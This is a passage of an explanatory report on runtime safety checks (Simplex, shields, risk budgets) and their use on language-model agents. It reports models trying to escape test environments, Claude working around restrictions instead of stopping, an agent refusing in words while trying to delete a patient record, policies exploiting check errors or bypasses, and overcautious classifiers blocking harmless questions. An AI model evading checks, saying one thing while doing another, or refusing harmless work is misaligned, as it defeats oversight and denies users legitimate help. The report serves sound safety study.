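| What it needs at the start | A baseline policy | A policy known to be below the limit | A cautious estimate of the new version's effects |

Suppose 10,000 trusted deliveries come before a policy that causes 60 collisions in a row. With a trusted risk of 0.1% and a budget of 1% per delivery, conservative exploration allows this, because the trusted deliveries left room in the budget for about 90 collisions. Zero-violation learning does not allow it, because the policy's risk on each of those 60 deliveries is far above 1%. Under phased release with a total budget of 50 collisions, the 60 collisions would count as ruin.

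A policy that steadily collides in 0.9% of deliveries satisfies the first two limits, yet it causes about 9,000 collisions in a million deliveries. An operator who has promised a city a fixed maximum number of collisions therefore needs a limit on the total. Phased release provides one, but its limit covers only the harm that the new policy adds, so the operator must first subtract the slow controller's expected collisions from the promised maximum.

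## What do shields and fallback controllers guarantee?

Shields and fallback controllers guarantee that a system stays within its safety limits whatever the untrusted policy proposes. This holds only if the model behind the check is accurate, the fallback works from every state where it might have to take over, and no action can reach the machine without passing the check. Because the guarantee relies on this model, where a learned threshold relies on calibration data, it can cover a policy that nobody has tested.

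### The Simplex architecture

Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, described the Simplex architecture in his 2001 article "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". A Simplex system has a complex controller that performs well but that nobody can fully verify, a simple controller that engineers have verified, and a rule for switching between them. Crenshaw (2008), in a thesis that Sha supervised, describes Simplex as a general technique for keeping the safety of one algorithm while gaining the features of another.

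*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates the idea with two programs that sort lists. Engineers have proved the slow one correct but cannot verify the fast one. The system lets the fast program rearrange the items but not add, delete or change any of them. The system then checks that the result is in order, which takes a single pass through the list. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead. The output is therefore always correct, no matter how the fast program works.

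A steering command is harder to check than a sorted list, because there may be no way to tell whether it is the right command. Sha's system carries out a command if the simple controller could still recover from the resulting state, and rejects it otherwise.

Sha's example from practice is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller is sophisticated software written for that aircraft, and its secondary controller uses control laws that had been in service on the Boeing 747 for more than 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the conditions the secondary one can handle. The automatic ground collision avoidance system on the F-16 applies a similar rule to a human pilot. It takes over when the aircraft is about to lose its last chance to pull up, flies the recovery and hands control back.

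### A braking example

Suppose the delivery robot is moving at 2 metres per second towards a parked car, and its fallback brakes at 1 metre per second squared. With speed v and braking rate b, its stopping distance is

v²/(2b) = 2²/(2 × 1) = 2 metres.

Switching when the car is 2 metres away may be too late. If the system checks the distance every half second, the robot can travel another metre before the next check. The fast controller may therefore keep control only if the free distance is at least 3 metres, which leaves 1 metre for that travel and 2 metres for braking. If it keeps control at 2.5 metres, the fallback starts braking with 1.5 metres left, and the robot hits the car at 1 metre per second.

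This rule assumes the robot's speed stays constant between checks. If the fast controller can accelerate at 1 metre per second squared, the robot could cover 1.125 metres and be moving at 2.5 metres per second by the next check. It would then need 3.125 metres to stop, so the rule must require a total of 4.25 metres.

The recoverable region, as Yang, Islam and colleagues call it, is the set of states from which the fallback can keep the system safe. They find it with barrier certificates, which are mathematical proofs that the system cannot leave a safe set. For the robot, let h be the free distance minus the stopping distance. While the fallback brakes, both distances shrink at the same rate, so h stays constant. A robot that starts braking with h at zero or above therefore stops before it reaches the car.

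The general guarantee follows by induction and doesn't depend on how the fast controller chooses its actions. The robot starts in the recoverable region, and the rule lets the fast controller act only if every state the robot could reach by the next check is also in that region. Otherwise the fallback takes over and keeps the robot in the region.

The guarantee does depend on the rest of the system. According to Sha, engineers have to verify that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple controller, that the simple controller always runs on time, and that it works correctly despite every fault the design is meant to survive.

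### Shields in reinforcement learning

In the braking example, an engineer supplies the fallback and works out the switching rule. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues showed in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) how a computer can derive both from a safety requirement and a model.

1. Write the requirement in a formal language that can describe events over time, such as "the water level always stays below 100 litres".
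2. Build a simplified model of the environment that includes everything the environment might do.
3. Treat the problem as a game in which the environment tries to cause a violation. Find every state from which the system can stay safe, however the environment plays.
4. At each step, allow only actions that are sure to lead to another of these states.

Their example is a water tank that holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. Each second, 1 to 2 litres flow in if the inlet valve is open, and 0 to 1 litre flows out whether it is open or closed. To limit wear, the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds.

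The shield stops the learner from opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. At 94 litres, three seconds of maximum inflow with no outflow would bring the level to 100. When the level becomes too low, the shield keeps the valve open until the level reaches at least 4 litres, because three seconds with the valve closed could drain 3 litres. The computer finds these limits by solving a game with 602 states.

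A shield can either give the learner a list of safe actions or check each action the learner proposes and replace the unsafe ones. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shields interfere as little as possible given the model. The shields block an action only if it could lead to a violation in some environment consistent with that model.

They tested the method on robots in grid worlds, a simulated car, the Atari game Seaquest and the water tank. The car's shield took two seconds to compute. With the shield, the car never crashed, while an unshielded learner was still crashing at the end of training. Shielded learners also found good policies faster in most tests, though in Seaquest the shield did not affect the score. The theorem predicts these results because the models behind the shields correctly described the simulators.

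### Allowing a small probability of harm

A shield of this kind blocks any action that has even a tiny chance of causing harm. A shield with a risk budget must instead allow some dangerous actions while keeping their total risk within the budget.

Limiting the risk of each action separately does not keep the total risk within a budget. Suppose a delivery robot can take three shortcuts on its route, each with a 0.5% risk of collision, and the budget is 1% per delivery. A shield that allows any action with a risk below 1% would let the robot take all three, for a total risk of about 1.5%. Early probabilistic shields, called δ-shields, block an action only if it is much riskier than the safest one available, and they also set no limit on the total risk.

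Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, solve the problem by tracking the remaining budget. Let q be the probability of harm still allowed in the current state, and m(s′) the lowest probability of harm that any policy can achieve from a possible next state s′. Before acting, the agent assigns a new budget q(s′) to each possible next state, subject to

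Σ P(s′)q(s′) ≤ q and q(s′) ≥ m(s′).

Suppose the robot has a risk budget of 1% and is considering a crossing. It has a 90% chance of reaching the far side, where it can finish without risk, and a 10% chance of getting stuck on a traffic island, where even the safest route has a 5% risk. The risk from the island takes up 0.1 × 5%, or 0.5 percentage points, of the budget, so the crossing is allowed. If the robot reaches the far side, its budget for the rest of the trip is the other 0.5 points divided by 0.9, or about 0.56%. If it gets stuck, its budget rises to 5%, but the average over both outcomes is still 1%.

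Because the average budget never rises, the probability of harm over the whole run stays within the original limit during and after training. The team tested the method with limits of 0.1% to 5% per run, in simulations with up to 100,000 states. The shielded learner stayed safe throughout but learned more slowly than an unshielded one, especially where the direct route to the goal was dangerous. It never needed more than 100,000 steps. Two standard methods for learning under a safety limit also seemed to learn the limit, but the shielded learner clearly outperformed both in every test.

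### No shield can allow every safe policy

*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák et al., 2026) proves that a shield with a risk limit strictly between 0 and 100% cannot in general both guarantee safety and leave every safe policy unchanged.

Suppose half of all deliveries start at a north gate and half at a south gate. Each gate has a shortcut with a 2% risk, and the budget is 1% per delivery. A policy that takes only one of the shortcuts has an average risk of 1%, while a policy that takes both has a risk of 2%. When a delivery starts at the north gate, the shield cannot observe what the policy would have done at the south gate. It must therefore either allow both shortcuts, which allows the unsafe policy, or block one, which interferes with a safe policy.

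The designer therefore has to decide in advance where the system may use its risk budget. Heck and colleagues instead base this on a log of choices the agent wanted to make. Their shield starts by allowing only the safest actions, then goes through the log. It adds each choice to the allowed list if even the riskiest policy the shield would then permit stays within the limit. An online version updates the list after every run. Updating it during a run would break the guarantee. The policy could then use both shortcuts, because a delivery from the north gate would unlock the north one and a delivery from the south gate would unlock the south one.

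The table shows results for an agent that pursued reward and ignored safety, in simulations of power management and drone delivery. Each cell gives the risk per run, followed by the share of the agent's actions that the shield allowed.

| Task and risk limit per run | No shield | Zero-risk shield | δ-shield | Online shield |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Power management, 1% | 47.9%, all | 0%, 77% | 47.9%, all | 1.0%, 79% |
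| Power management, 5% | 47.9%, all | 0%, 77% | 47.9%, all | 4.7%, 84% |
| Power management, 20% | 47.9%, all | 0%, 77% | 47.9%, all | 6.2%, 87% |
| Drone delivery, 1% | 24.0%, all | 0%, 21% | 0.1%, 21% | 0.9%, 21% |
| Drone delivery, 5% | 24.0%, all | 0%, 21% | 0.1%, 21% | 4.9%, 25% |
| Drone delivery, 20% | 24.0%, all | 0%, 21% | 24.0%, all | 16.0%, 54% |

The δ-shield was nearly useless here because it allowed either all of the agent's actions or only slightly more than the zero-risk shield did. The online shield stayed within every limit. But at a limit of 1%, it allowed at most two percentage points more of the agent's actions than the zero-risk shield, so an operator with a small budget might gain little from it. The online shield handled at least 700 decisions per second, which is fast enough for many uses.

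### How retries defeat a check

A shield computed from an exact model makes no mistakes, but many real checks are statistical, such as running a few simulations of each proposed action or using a neural network to judge whether the action is safe. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) analyses when the safety guarantee of such a system does not depend on the component that proposes the actions.

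They start with a check that wrongly accepts an unsafe action 5% of the time. Suppose that every action the untrusted policy proposes is unsafe, and that it tries again after each rejection. If the errors are independent, the chance that the check accepts an unsafe action within k tries is

1 − (1 − 0.05)^k.

If a check has an independent 5% chance of wrongly accepting each proposal, the chance that it wrongly accepts at least one is 40% after 10 tries and 92% after 50. The policy does not have to be hostile for this to happen, because planning systems normally retry after a rejection. If the check instead errs on either every proposal or none, the chance stays at 5% however many tries there are. If it never errs on more than one proposal, the chance is 50% after 10 tries and 100% after 20.

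An operator could allow ten proposals and make the check ten times stricter, with an error rate of 0.5% per proposal. That would keep the total error rate at or below 5% for ten proposals fixed in advance. This limit would fail if the policy could learn where the check makes mistakes and propose those actions.

### Certifying the whole set of actions

Wan and colleagues fix this by certifying a whole set of actions before the untrusted policy chooses one. The 5% is then the allowed probability that the set contains any unsafe action. However many times the policy retries, it can do harm only if the set contains such an action.

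They prove that this condition is necessary and sufficient. An unsafe proposal can get through only if the set contains an unsafe action, and if it contains one, the worst possible policy will propose it. The highest probability of executing an unsafe proposal, over all possible policies, therefore equals the probability that the set contains an unsafe action.

In practice, the system has to build the set from an estimate of the current state. It can do this by allowing only actions that are safe in every state that the estimate hasn't ruled out. If the robot's sensors put the parked car between 3.2 and 4 metres away, the braking rule should use 3.2. Over a run of T steps, the probability of a violation is then at most

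Γ + (ε_1 + … + ε_T) + η.

Γ is the probability that the true state ever falls outside the estimated range. Each ε_t is the probability that the calculation at step t allows an action it should have excluded. The last term, η, is the remaining risk in the design itself, such as the risk that a fallback fails even when it takes over in time.

Suppose a delivery has 100 steps, Γ is 0.3%, η is 0.2% and each ε_t is 0.005%. The total just meets a budget of 1% per delivery. If each ε_t were 5%, their sum alone would be 500%, and the bound would guarantee nothing. Wan and colleagues recommend a fixed calculation with no random element, which can make every ε_t zero. The total would then be 0.5%.

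The state estimate needs as much care as the set of actions, because separate error margins can make the whole estimate look more reliable than it is. If a robot estimates 13 quantities and each has an independent 95% chance of being within its range, all 13 are within their ranges only 51% of the time.

The theorem also has a no-bypass condition. The system must carry out a proposal only if it is in the certified set and use the fallback otherwise, and the untrusted policy must have no other way to control the machine. The policy's statements can safely narrow the certified set but must not be able to enlarge it. For example, a rule that skips the check whenever the policy reports high confidence would be a bypass, because a bad policy could always report high confidence.

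If all of these conditions hold, an operator can retrain or replace the untrusted policy, even in the middle of a run, without redoing the safety argument. A worse policy triggers the fallback more often and gets less done, but the risk bound stays the same. The classic Simplex design is a special case with one proposal per step, perfect knowledge of the state and a fixed rule, so η is the only term left in the bound. The analysis has proofs but no experiments, so it does not show how small these terms can be on a real machine.

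### What the sensors cannot tell apart

A check is only as good as its information. Suppose driving at full speed is safe on wet pavement but not on ice, and the two look similar to the robot's sensors. Let a be the probability that the check allows full speed on ice, and b the probability that it blocks full speed on wet pavement. Let d be the total variation distance between the sensor readings from the two surfaces, which is 0 if they are indistinguishable and 1 if they never overlap. Wan and colleagues prove that

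a + b + d ≥ 1.

This is because the check responds only to the readings, so its chance of allowing full speed can differ between the two surfaces by at most d. If the surfaces look identical and the operator wants a to be at most 1%, the check must block full speed on wet pavement at least 99% of the time. If d is 0.9, it must still block full speed on wet pavement at least 9% of the time.

More readings help only if the sensors pick up some difference between the surfaces. Otherwise, d stays at zero however long the robot waits. For one common type of sensor model, the bound on d grows with the square root of the number of readings, so a bound of 5% for one reading becomes 50% for 100.

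The operator can still run the system safely by ruling out ice in advance, for example by keeping the robot indoors in freezing weather. They can also restrict the robot to speeds that are safe on both surfaces, or hand control to the fallback if no such speed exists. With a risk budget, they can instead knowingly accept the danger. If one crossing in 1,000 is icy and full speed on ice always causes an accident, driving at full speed everywhere adds 0.1 percentage points to the average risk per crossing.

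### If the model is wrong

The most serious objection is that the guarantee applies to the model, and the real world may differ from it. If ice halves the robot's braking rate, its stopping distance at 2 metres per second doubles to 4 metres. If the fallback then takes control 3 metres from the parked car, as the original rule allows, the robot would hit the car at 1 metre per second.

Alshiekh and colleagues call the need for a model the main downside of shielding, but argue that it is unavoidable because, if the safety of an action depends on the situation, something has to supply that information. Their shield stops restricting the learner once the environment does something the model rules out. An operator would do better to treat this as a reason to stop.

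The model can include uncertainty about its probabilities. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) estimate a range for each unknown probability from samples, then build a shield that is safe for the worst values in those ranges. The ranges are wide when data are scarce. Suppose the model has 100 unknown probabilities, including the chance that the brakes fail, and the operator wants 95% confidence that every range contains the true value. If the brakes never fail in testing, the shield must still allow for a failure rate of up to 56% after 10 trials, 0.83% after 1,000 and 0.04% after 20,000.

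They compared this method with a shield that treated the estimated probabilities as exact. That shield often missed its safety target when it had a small or moderate number of samples. The robust shields met their targets whenever the team could build them, but they earned less reward at first. With too few samples, the team could not build one. Each test had only 45 evaluation runs, 15 for each of three random seeds. Even if none of those runs had a violation, the true violation rate could still be about 6%, so the evidence for small budgets comes mainly from the proof.

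The proof also needs samples from a simulator or past operation, and it assumes that the operator either knows which events are possible or can set a minimum probability for every possible event. Brorholt and Galesloot (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the possible events are known and estimate their probabilities while the agent explores. They list deciding when to recompute the shield as one of the challenges this raises.

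A correct model can still receive wrong information. Flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX pushed the nose down in response to faulty sensor readings, which led to the crashes of Lion Air Flight 610 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends a Simplex layer beneath machines that use large AI models to interpret their surroundings. It warns that sensor noise and unfamiliar conditions carry over into the simplified picture of the world that the checks use. It proposes that components report "unknown" when their assumptions fail, so the rest of the system can respond.

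### If the fallback is unsafe

A switching rule has to prevent the untrusted policy from entering any state that the fallback cannot handle. For example, stopping is a good fallback on a pavement but a bad one on a railway crossing. Finding such states in advance may be very hard when the machine is complicated.

*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that checks during operation can replace verifying the fallback in advance. For example, a robot could keep a stopping plan that it has already checked from its present position. It would let its fast controller act only after finding a valid stopping plan for the next position. Otherwise, it would carry out the plan it has. Engineers can then use a more capable fallback that they couldn't verify for every state, but the robot needs a reliable model and enough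 time to check each plan.

The fallback may also act too slowly. Existing methods for designing backup controllers do not consider a real-time deadline for correcting a dangerous course, according to *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (Adhikary and Dey, 2026). A fallback that is certain to return the robot to the pavement eventually may not do so before the next car arrives.

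### If the shield is too cautious

A shield can keep risk within the limit but block so many of the untrusted policy's actions that there is little point in using that policy. In one test, Heck and colleagues used a small corridor with slippery floors and a pit. The reward-seeking agent fell in on 12.5% of runs, so it already met a limit of 20% per run. The zero-risk shield still blocked 98% of its actions. The online shield blocked 6% of them at the 20% limit and 80% at a 10% limit. At a 5% limit, it was as restrictive as the zero-risk shield.

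Part of this caution comes from uncertainty, which better sensors and more data can reduce. If the robot can narrow its estimate of the distance to the parked car from between 2.8 and 4 metres to between 3.2 and 3.6, the fast controller can keep control at a speed where it would otherwise have to hand over. The rest of the caution comes from the task. If every useful route has a 3% risk and the budget is 1%, a shield that allowed them all would be faulty.

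### If the policy comes to depend on the shield

A policy trained with a shield may never learn to act safely without it. When the shield replaces an unsafe action, the designer must choose what reward the learner gets for proposing it. If the learner gets the reward earned by the safe replacement, it has no reason to stop proposing the unsafe action. A penalty discourages the proposal, but Alshiekh and colleagues note that the final policy may still contain unsafe actions. They conclude that the shield must stay on after training under either reward scheme.

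*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents the same effect as an advantage. In one of its test environments, an opponent tries to catch the agent, and the shield lets the agent learn its task without having to learn by trial and error how to escape. This works well while the shield is running, but a delivery robot trained this way might drive at full speed towards every kerb because the fallback had always braked for it. Without its shield, it would then be more dangerous than a robot that had learned to slow down. An operator can check for this dependence by running the policy in a simulator with the shield off.

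## Do the conditions hold for language-model agents?

The conditions hold only partly for language-model agents, which are programs in which a language model carries out a task by calling tools, for example to edit files, run commands or open web pages. The conditions are easiest to meet when the agent works on copies of files in a closed workspace, and much harder to meet when it sends emails, makes payments or acts on loosely worded requests.

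### Four possible fallbacks

The delivery robot can usually fall back on stopping at the kerb. A language-model agent has four obvious fallbacks, but each can do harm in some situations.

| Fallback | Works well when | Can do harm when |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refuse the task | Nothing has started yet | Someone urgently needs the result |
| Stop partway | Each finished step is harmless by itself | Later steps complete or repair earlier ones |
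| Ask a person | The person can judge the action and answers in time | Waiting is costly, or the person approves without checking |
| Use an older or smaller model | The danger comes from the main model's greater ability | The danger comes from mistakes |

Anthropic uses the second in its own tests. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that detects when a model tries to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access. The system then blocks the tool call, ends the task and alerts a person. Stopping is a good fallback there because nobody needs the test to finish.

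In a database migration, by contrast, stopping partway can cause harm. Suppose an agent is moving a shop's orders to a new database. It copies the old orders, switches the website to the new database, and then copies the orders that arrived in the meantime. If a monitor stops it after the second step, the late orders are missing from the database the shop now uses, and the warehouse never ships them. Stopping one step earlier would have been harmless, because the shop would still be using the old database.

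An agent that asks a person for approval may end up stopping. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* advises developers whose agents can take sensitive cybersecurity actions to pause ambiguous or high-risk changes for human approval, and to block them if no review is available. If an agent is replacing stolen passwords at 3 a.m. and waits an hour for approval, the thief has another hour to use them. Reviewers also make mistakes. If one task in ten includes a harmful proposal and the reviewer wrongly approves a fifth of those, the risk of approving a harmful proposal is 2% per task.

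### Fallback to a less capable model in products

Developers already use a weaker model as a fallback. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each request. When a classifier detects a request in a restricted area, the system can send that request to a less capable Opus model. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* lists Opus 5 as the replacement for biology requests and Opus 4.8 for offensive cybersecurity. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's early figure that more than 95% of Fable sessions had no fallback.

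OpenAI similarly routes some high-risk cybersecurity traffic to a less capable model, according to its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), which covers a coding model. In June 2026, OpenAI also told users that they could retry some flagged requests with a faster, less capable model. A later version, *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, mentions only a delay or a withheld answer.

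These systems switch case by case, as in the threshold rule, but they trust the fallback only because it is less capable. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that Opus 5 cannot give a malicious user as much help with biology as Fable 5 can. That makes Opus 5 a trusted policy against misuse but not against accidents, since a weaker model that takes over a database migration may be more likely to delete the wrong table.

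Even against misuse, the fallback helps only if the weaker model would do less harm with the same request. In June 2026, Anthropic trained a classifier to catch a type of request that had led Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities, and sent those requests to Opus 4.8. But Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 could identify the same vulnerabilities. For those requests, the fallback removes almost no risk, while the new classifier flags more coding and debugging work that is harmless. Anthropic defends blocking such borderline requests as a safety margin. If the classifier misses a request just inside the margin, that request is probably harmless.

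The margin was very wide at launch. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that asking "What is protein?" triggered a downgrade. Anthropic later retrained the classifier to recognize more harmless questions, which reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% in its tests.

Switching models in the middle of a task creates further problems. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Refusals and fallback*, when a classifier interrupts a streaming response, the fallback model receives the text written so far but not the reasoning or tool calls in that response. If the application has already run one of those tool calls, the fallback model has no record of it and may repeat it. The application can avoid this by waiting for the complete response before running any tool calls.

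After a fallback, the system usually sends later requests in the same conversation straight to the weaker model for about an hour, so the weaker model may end up doing much of a long task because of one false alarm. If the weaker model is overloaded, the developer gets the original refusal instead. So an operator who relies on a second model also has to check that a refusal at that point would be safe.

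The switch must also be visible to anyone who wants to measure risk. Fortune (2026) reported that Fable 5 originally downgraded some requests about advanced AI development without telling the user, and that Anthropic made these downgrades visible after complaints. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes independent testers who could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. Their scores partly measured the mix of models. To measure the untrusted policy's own risk, an operator has to separate its responses from the trusted policy's, which is possible when each response is labeled with the model that wrote it.

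### Can the operator measure the loss?

Every method that learns from data requires data on how much harm past actions did. Harm done by an agent may be discovered late or not at all. A flaw in a program the agent wrote may go unnoticed until someone exploits it two years later, and until then the operator's records list the task as safe. If only 40% of violations are discovered before calibration, a measured risk of 0.5% per task corresponds to a true risk of 1.25%.

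An agent's loss can't be measured from its written answers alone. In *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) asked agents to delete a patient's record "just for fun". In one run, the agent refused, calling the request unethical and illegal, but then read the patient database several times and tried to run code that would remove the record. A loss based on the written answer would have been zero. The researchers therefore scored words and actions separately. They tested older models, such as GPT-4o, on only four tasks, so their study shows that this mismatch can happen but gives little evidence of how often it happens with current agents.

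Using another model to label the harm introduces errors. OpenAI tested the monitor for GPT-5.3-Codex on deliberately difficult examples. It flagged 77.8% of the user prompts that experts had labelled harmful or high-risk, but only 37.1% of the prompts it flagged had that label. Counting flags would have overstated the number of such prompts by a factor of about 2.1. On ordinary records with fewer borderline cases, false alarms might be rarer, and the same monitor could undercount violations because it misses some. An operator needs people to check a random sample of both flagged and unflagged tasks.

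The loss must also have a known maximum. An agent with access to a company's accounts could waste a few euros or empty them. If the budget is an expected loss of €10 per task and the worst possible loss is €1 million, conformal risk control needs at least 99,999 past tasks, even if none of them did any damage, because it allows for the worst loss on the next task. A spending limit of €1,000 would reduce that number to 99. Recording each task only as 1 for a violation or 0 for none avoids the large maximum but ignores severity.

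### Can the operator calculate the probabilities?

The ratio cap and importance weighting require the probability of each action under both policies. For a language model, the probability of a whole command is the product of its tokens' probabilities. An operator who runs an open-weight model can get the token probabilities directly. Providers of closed models often don't supply them, especially for hidden reasoning before the command.

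Even with an open model, many token sequences can produce the same action. Suppose both policies delete a temporary folder in 10% of tasks. The trusted policy nearly always uses one command and uses a second, equivalent command in only 0.01% of tasks. The untrusted policy always uses the second command. The action is equally likely under both policies, but the second command is 1,000 times as likely under the untrusted one.

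A cap on every complete token sequence is still safe in this case, because if no sequence becomes more than β times as likely, no group of sequences can either. But a cap of 10 would restrict a harmless change of wording. Importance weighting has a more serious problem. It would drop nearly all the trusted policy's records of deleting the folder and weight the few that use the second wording by 1,000.

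The operator could group commands by their effect and estimate each group's probability by sampling. This works for common actions but not for rare, dangerous ones. If an action doesn't appear in 1,000 independent samples, its true probability could still be as high as about 0.3%, so the estimate is too uncertain for a budget of 0.1%.

A coin flip before each task, a case-by-case switch and a shield do not need these probabilities. A switch is also easier to calibrate for agents than for robots, because the operator can give both policies copies of the same software project and compare the results, while nobody can replay a real road crossing with a different controller.

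### Do situations stay the same?

An agent's users, tools and attackers change, sometimes within days. Suppose an agent has a 0.5% risk per task when it reads ordinary web pages and a 20% risk when a page contains instructions written by an attacker. If 1% of tasks involve such a page, the average risk per task is about 0.7%. If that share rises above about 2.6%, the average risk exceeds a 1% budget, even though the agent hasn't changed.

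In the position paper *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) distinguish this environmental drift from generative drift, in which the model produces kinds of plans that nobody has seen before. They also point out that each step depends on the earlier ones. It is therefore safer to count each whole task once, as with repeated answers to the same maths problem, and to group tasks that share a user or project.

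If someone replaces the model, the operator must estimate the risks again from new runs. The model can change without the operator's involvement because Anthropic's default setting chooses the fallback model for the developer, and that choice can change with Anthropic's recommendations. Developers can instead name up to three specific models. Pinning the model keeps the trusted policy the same, but the websites it visits can still change.

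Outsiders can also influence which policy is in control. Anthropic's checks cover everything Fable 5 reads, including files and search results, so text the user didn't write can trigger a fallback. A threshold set on harmless documents may work very differently when someone has written a document to trigger a fallback.

### Actions that cannot be undone

A shield or Simplex switch needs a fallback that can recover from the next state. *Revisable by Design* (2026) divides an agent's state into its context, which is the text given to the model, and the state of the world. The context is always reversible because the system can delete the latest entries, but the state of the world is only partly reversible. Deleting the record of a sent email from the context doesn't remove the email from the recipient's inbox, and without that record the agent may send it again.

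Inside the computer, a rollback has to restore files, remove the failed steps from the saved session, and undo what the agent wrote to its long-term memory, according to *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026). Otherwise the agent may reload bad information from the session or memory in a later task. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, calls rollback the rarest capability it examined. Undoing external effects such as payments and deletions is rarer still.

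Compensation is a partial remedy. *POLAR* (2026) describes SagaLLM, a system that prepares a compensating action for each step in advance. If the task fails, the system runs these actions in reverse order. An agent that had booked a flight and then a hotel would cancel the hotel first and then the flight. But compensation may not restore the original state, because the airline may keep a fee or sell the last seat to someone else.

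Another remedy is to delay the irreversible part. *Cordon* (Dong, 2026) presents a system that keeps local changes reversible and holds back external effects until it has checked the whole task. In the shop example, such a system could prepare the new database and delay switching to it until it contained every order. Stopping at any earlier point would leave the old database in use. But an agent cannot hold back an email until the end of the task if it needs the reply to continue.

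*Parallax* (2026) recommends saving enough information to undo any destructive action on the operator's own systems, and requiring a person's approval for irreversible actions outside them. The operator has to classify the commands rather than the request, because OpenAI warns that simple instructions such as "clean the folder" can lead to commands that permanently delete data. The same deletion is reversible if a recent backup exists, so its classification can change from day to day.

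### Can the agent get around the check?

The no-bypass condition also needs a boundary outside the model, because instructing the model to stay within limits is not enough. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had sometimes worked around restrictions instead of stopping. GPT-5.3-Codex has such a boundary by default, a sandbox that blocks network access and stops the model from editing files outside the current workspace, although users can approve exceptions.

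### The case for several layers

Bensalem and colleagues argue that runtime assurance can work for agents if engineers divide it into three layers. They say a single check is not enough because the necessary information becomes available at different stages. Their example is a care-home robot told to visit three rooms, bring water if needed and avoid disturbing anyone's rest.

1. Before the robot starts, the user layer checks its plan against the instructions and rules. It rejects a plan that leaves out the water or schedules a visit during rest hours.
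2. The operational layer checks whether the current conditions are ones in which the robot has permission to act. It blocks one visit because a clinical procedure is under way in that room.
3. The functional layer monitors each movement. It makes the robot wait when a resident steps into the corridor.

For a coding agent, the corresponding questions might be whether the plan matches the request, whether the agent is connected to the test database or the live one, and whether each command stays within its limits.

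If p_U, p_O and p_F are the probabilities that the three layers meet their guarantees, the whole system is safe with probability at least

p_U + p_O + p_F − 2.

If each of the three layers fails in 0.5% of tasks, at least 98.5% of tasks are safe, whether or not the failures are independent. To meet a budget of 1% per task, the three failure rates must add up to no more than 1%. Each layer deals with a different danger, so a very reliable layer cannot make up for a weak one.

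If all three layers rely on the same language model, they may fail together. When every failure coincides, 99.5% of tasks are safe, so the 98.5% bound is still correct but too cautious. The paper also presents a formula as a tighter lower bound, which adds the probabilities of each pair of layers failing together. In this example the formula gives 100%, which is too high because it ignores the overlap among all three failures. The formula actually gives an upper limit on safety, so an operator should not use it as a guarantee.

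An exact calculation multiplies p_U by the operational layer's success rate when the user layer has succeeded, and then by the functional layer's success rate when both have. These rates are hard to estimate. The researchers consider an error of 4 percentage points in one of them, which would be four times a budget of 1%. They list dependent data, changing conditions and combining several uncertain estimates as unsolved problems, and have not tested the architecture.

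Bensalem and colleagues claim that three layers are the minimum, but one monitor that runs throughout the task could check the plan, the surroundings and each action. They would reply that such a monitor contains the same three stages, so their argument supports checking at several points more strongly than it supports building three separate components.

### Can anyone write the specification?

Every layer needs a rule that separates safe from unsafe behaviour. For some tasks, such as airline or retail customer service, company policies supply many of the rules. Turning an informal request into rules a computer can check is much harder, and Bensalem and colleagues list it as an open problem. They also reject ordinary shielding for agents because it needs a model of the environment. Nobody has a model of the web comparable to the ones engineers can build for a system like a water tank.

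Others who favour runtime assurance share some of these doubts. Zheng and colleagues recommend a Simplex layer but warn that applying formal verification directly to open-ended neural components raises severe specification problems. They would use large AI models as assistants and independently check the models' outputs wherever correctness can be defined. Yu and colleagues propose a Simplex-style check on agents' tool calls, but they consider it an open question how to adapt such safety methods to language models.

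Suppose a user asks an agent to tidy a project folder. The rule "never delete a file" may prevent it from doing the job, and no program can reliably check "never delete a file the user needs". A more practical, partial specification would let the agent write only inside the folder, deny it network access, and require the system to keep a copy of every deleted file for 30 days. Software can enforce these rules even though they don't define a tidy folder, and a user who notices a mistaken deletion within 30 days can get the file back.

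Rules of this kind work when the harm comes from what the agent can access or change, but they do much less when the harm comes from the work it produces. An agent that drafts a contract could follow every rule about files and networks and still leave out the clause that protects its client.

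## What have tests on language-model agents found?

Tests have found that risk budgets and instructions to stop make language-model agents safer, but many attacks still succeed, and a tight budget can prevent most of an agent's useful work. Only a few tests compared measured harm with a declared limit, and in those, some systems met the limit and others exceeded it.

### A budget for the worst outcomes

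Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety (TAS), the method of Pan and colleagues, gives each run one budget of 20 points and checks every step against what is left.

1. The agent chooses an action, and the system generates 200 possible outputs for that step.
2. The system gives each output a cost. Fixed rules look for warning signs, such as private data or an outside address, and a language model, GPT-5-mini, rates the risk as well.
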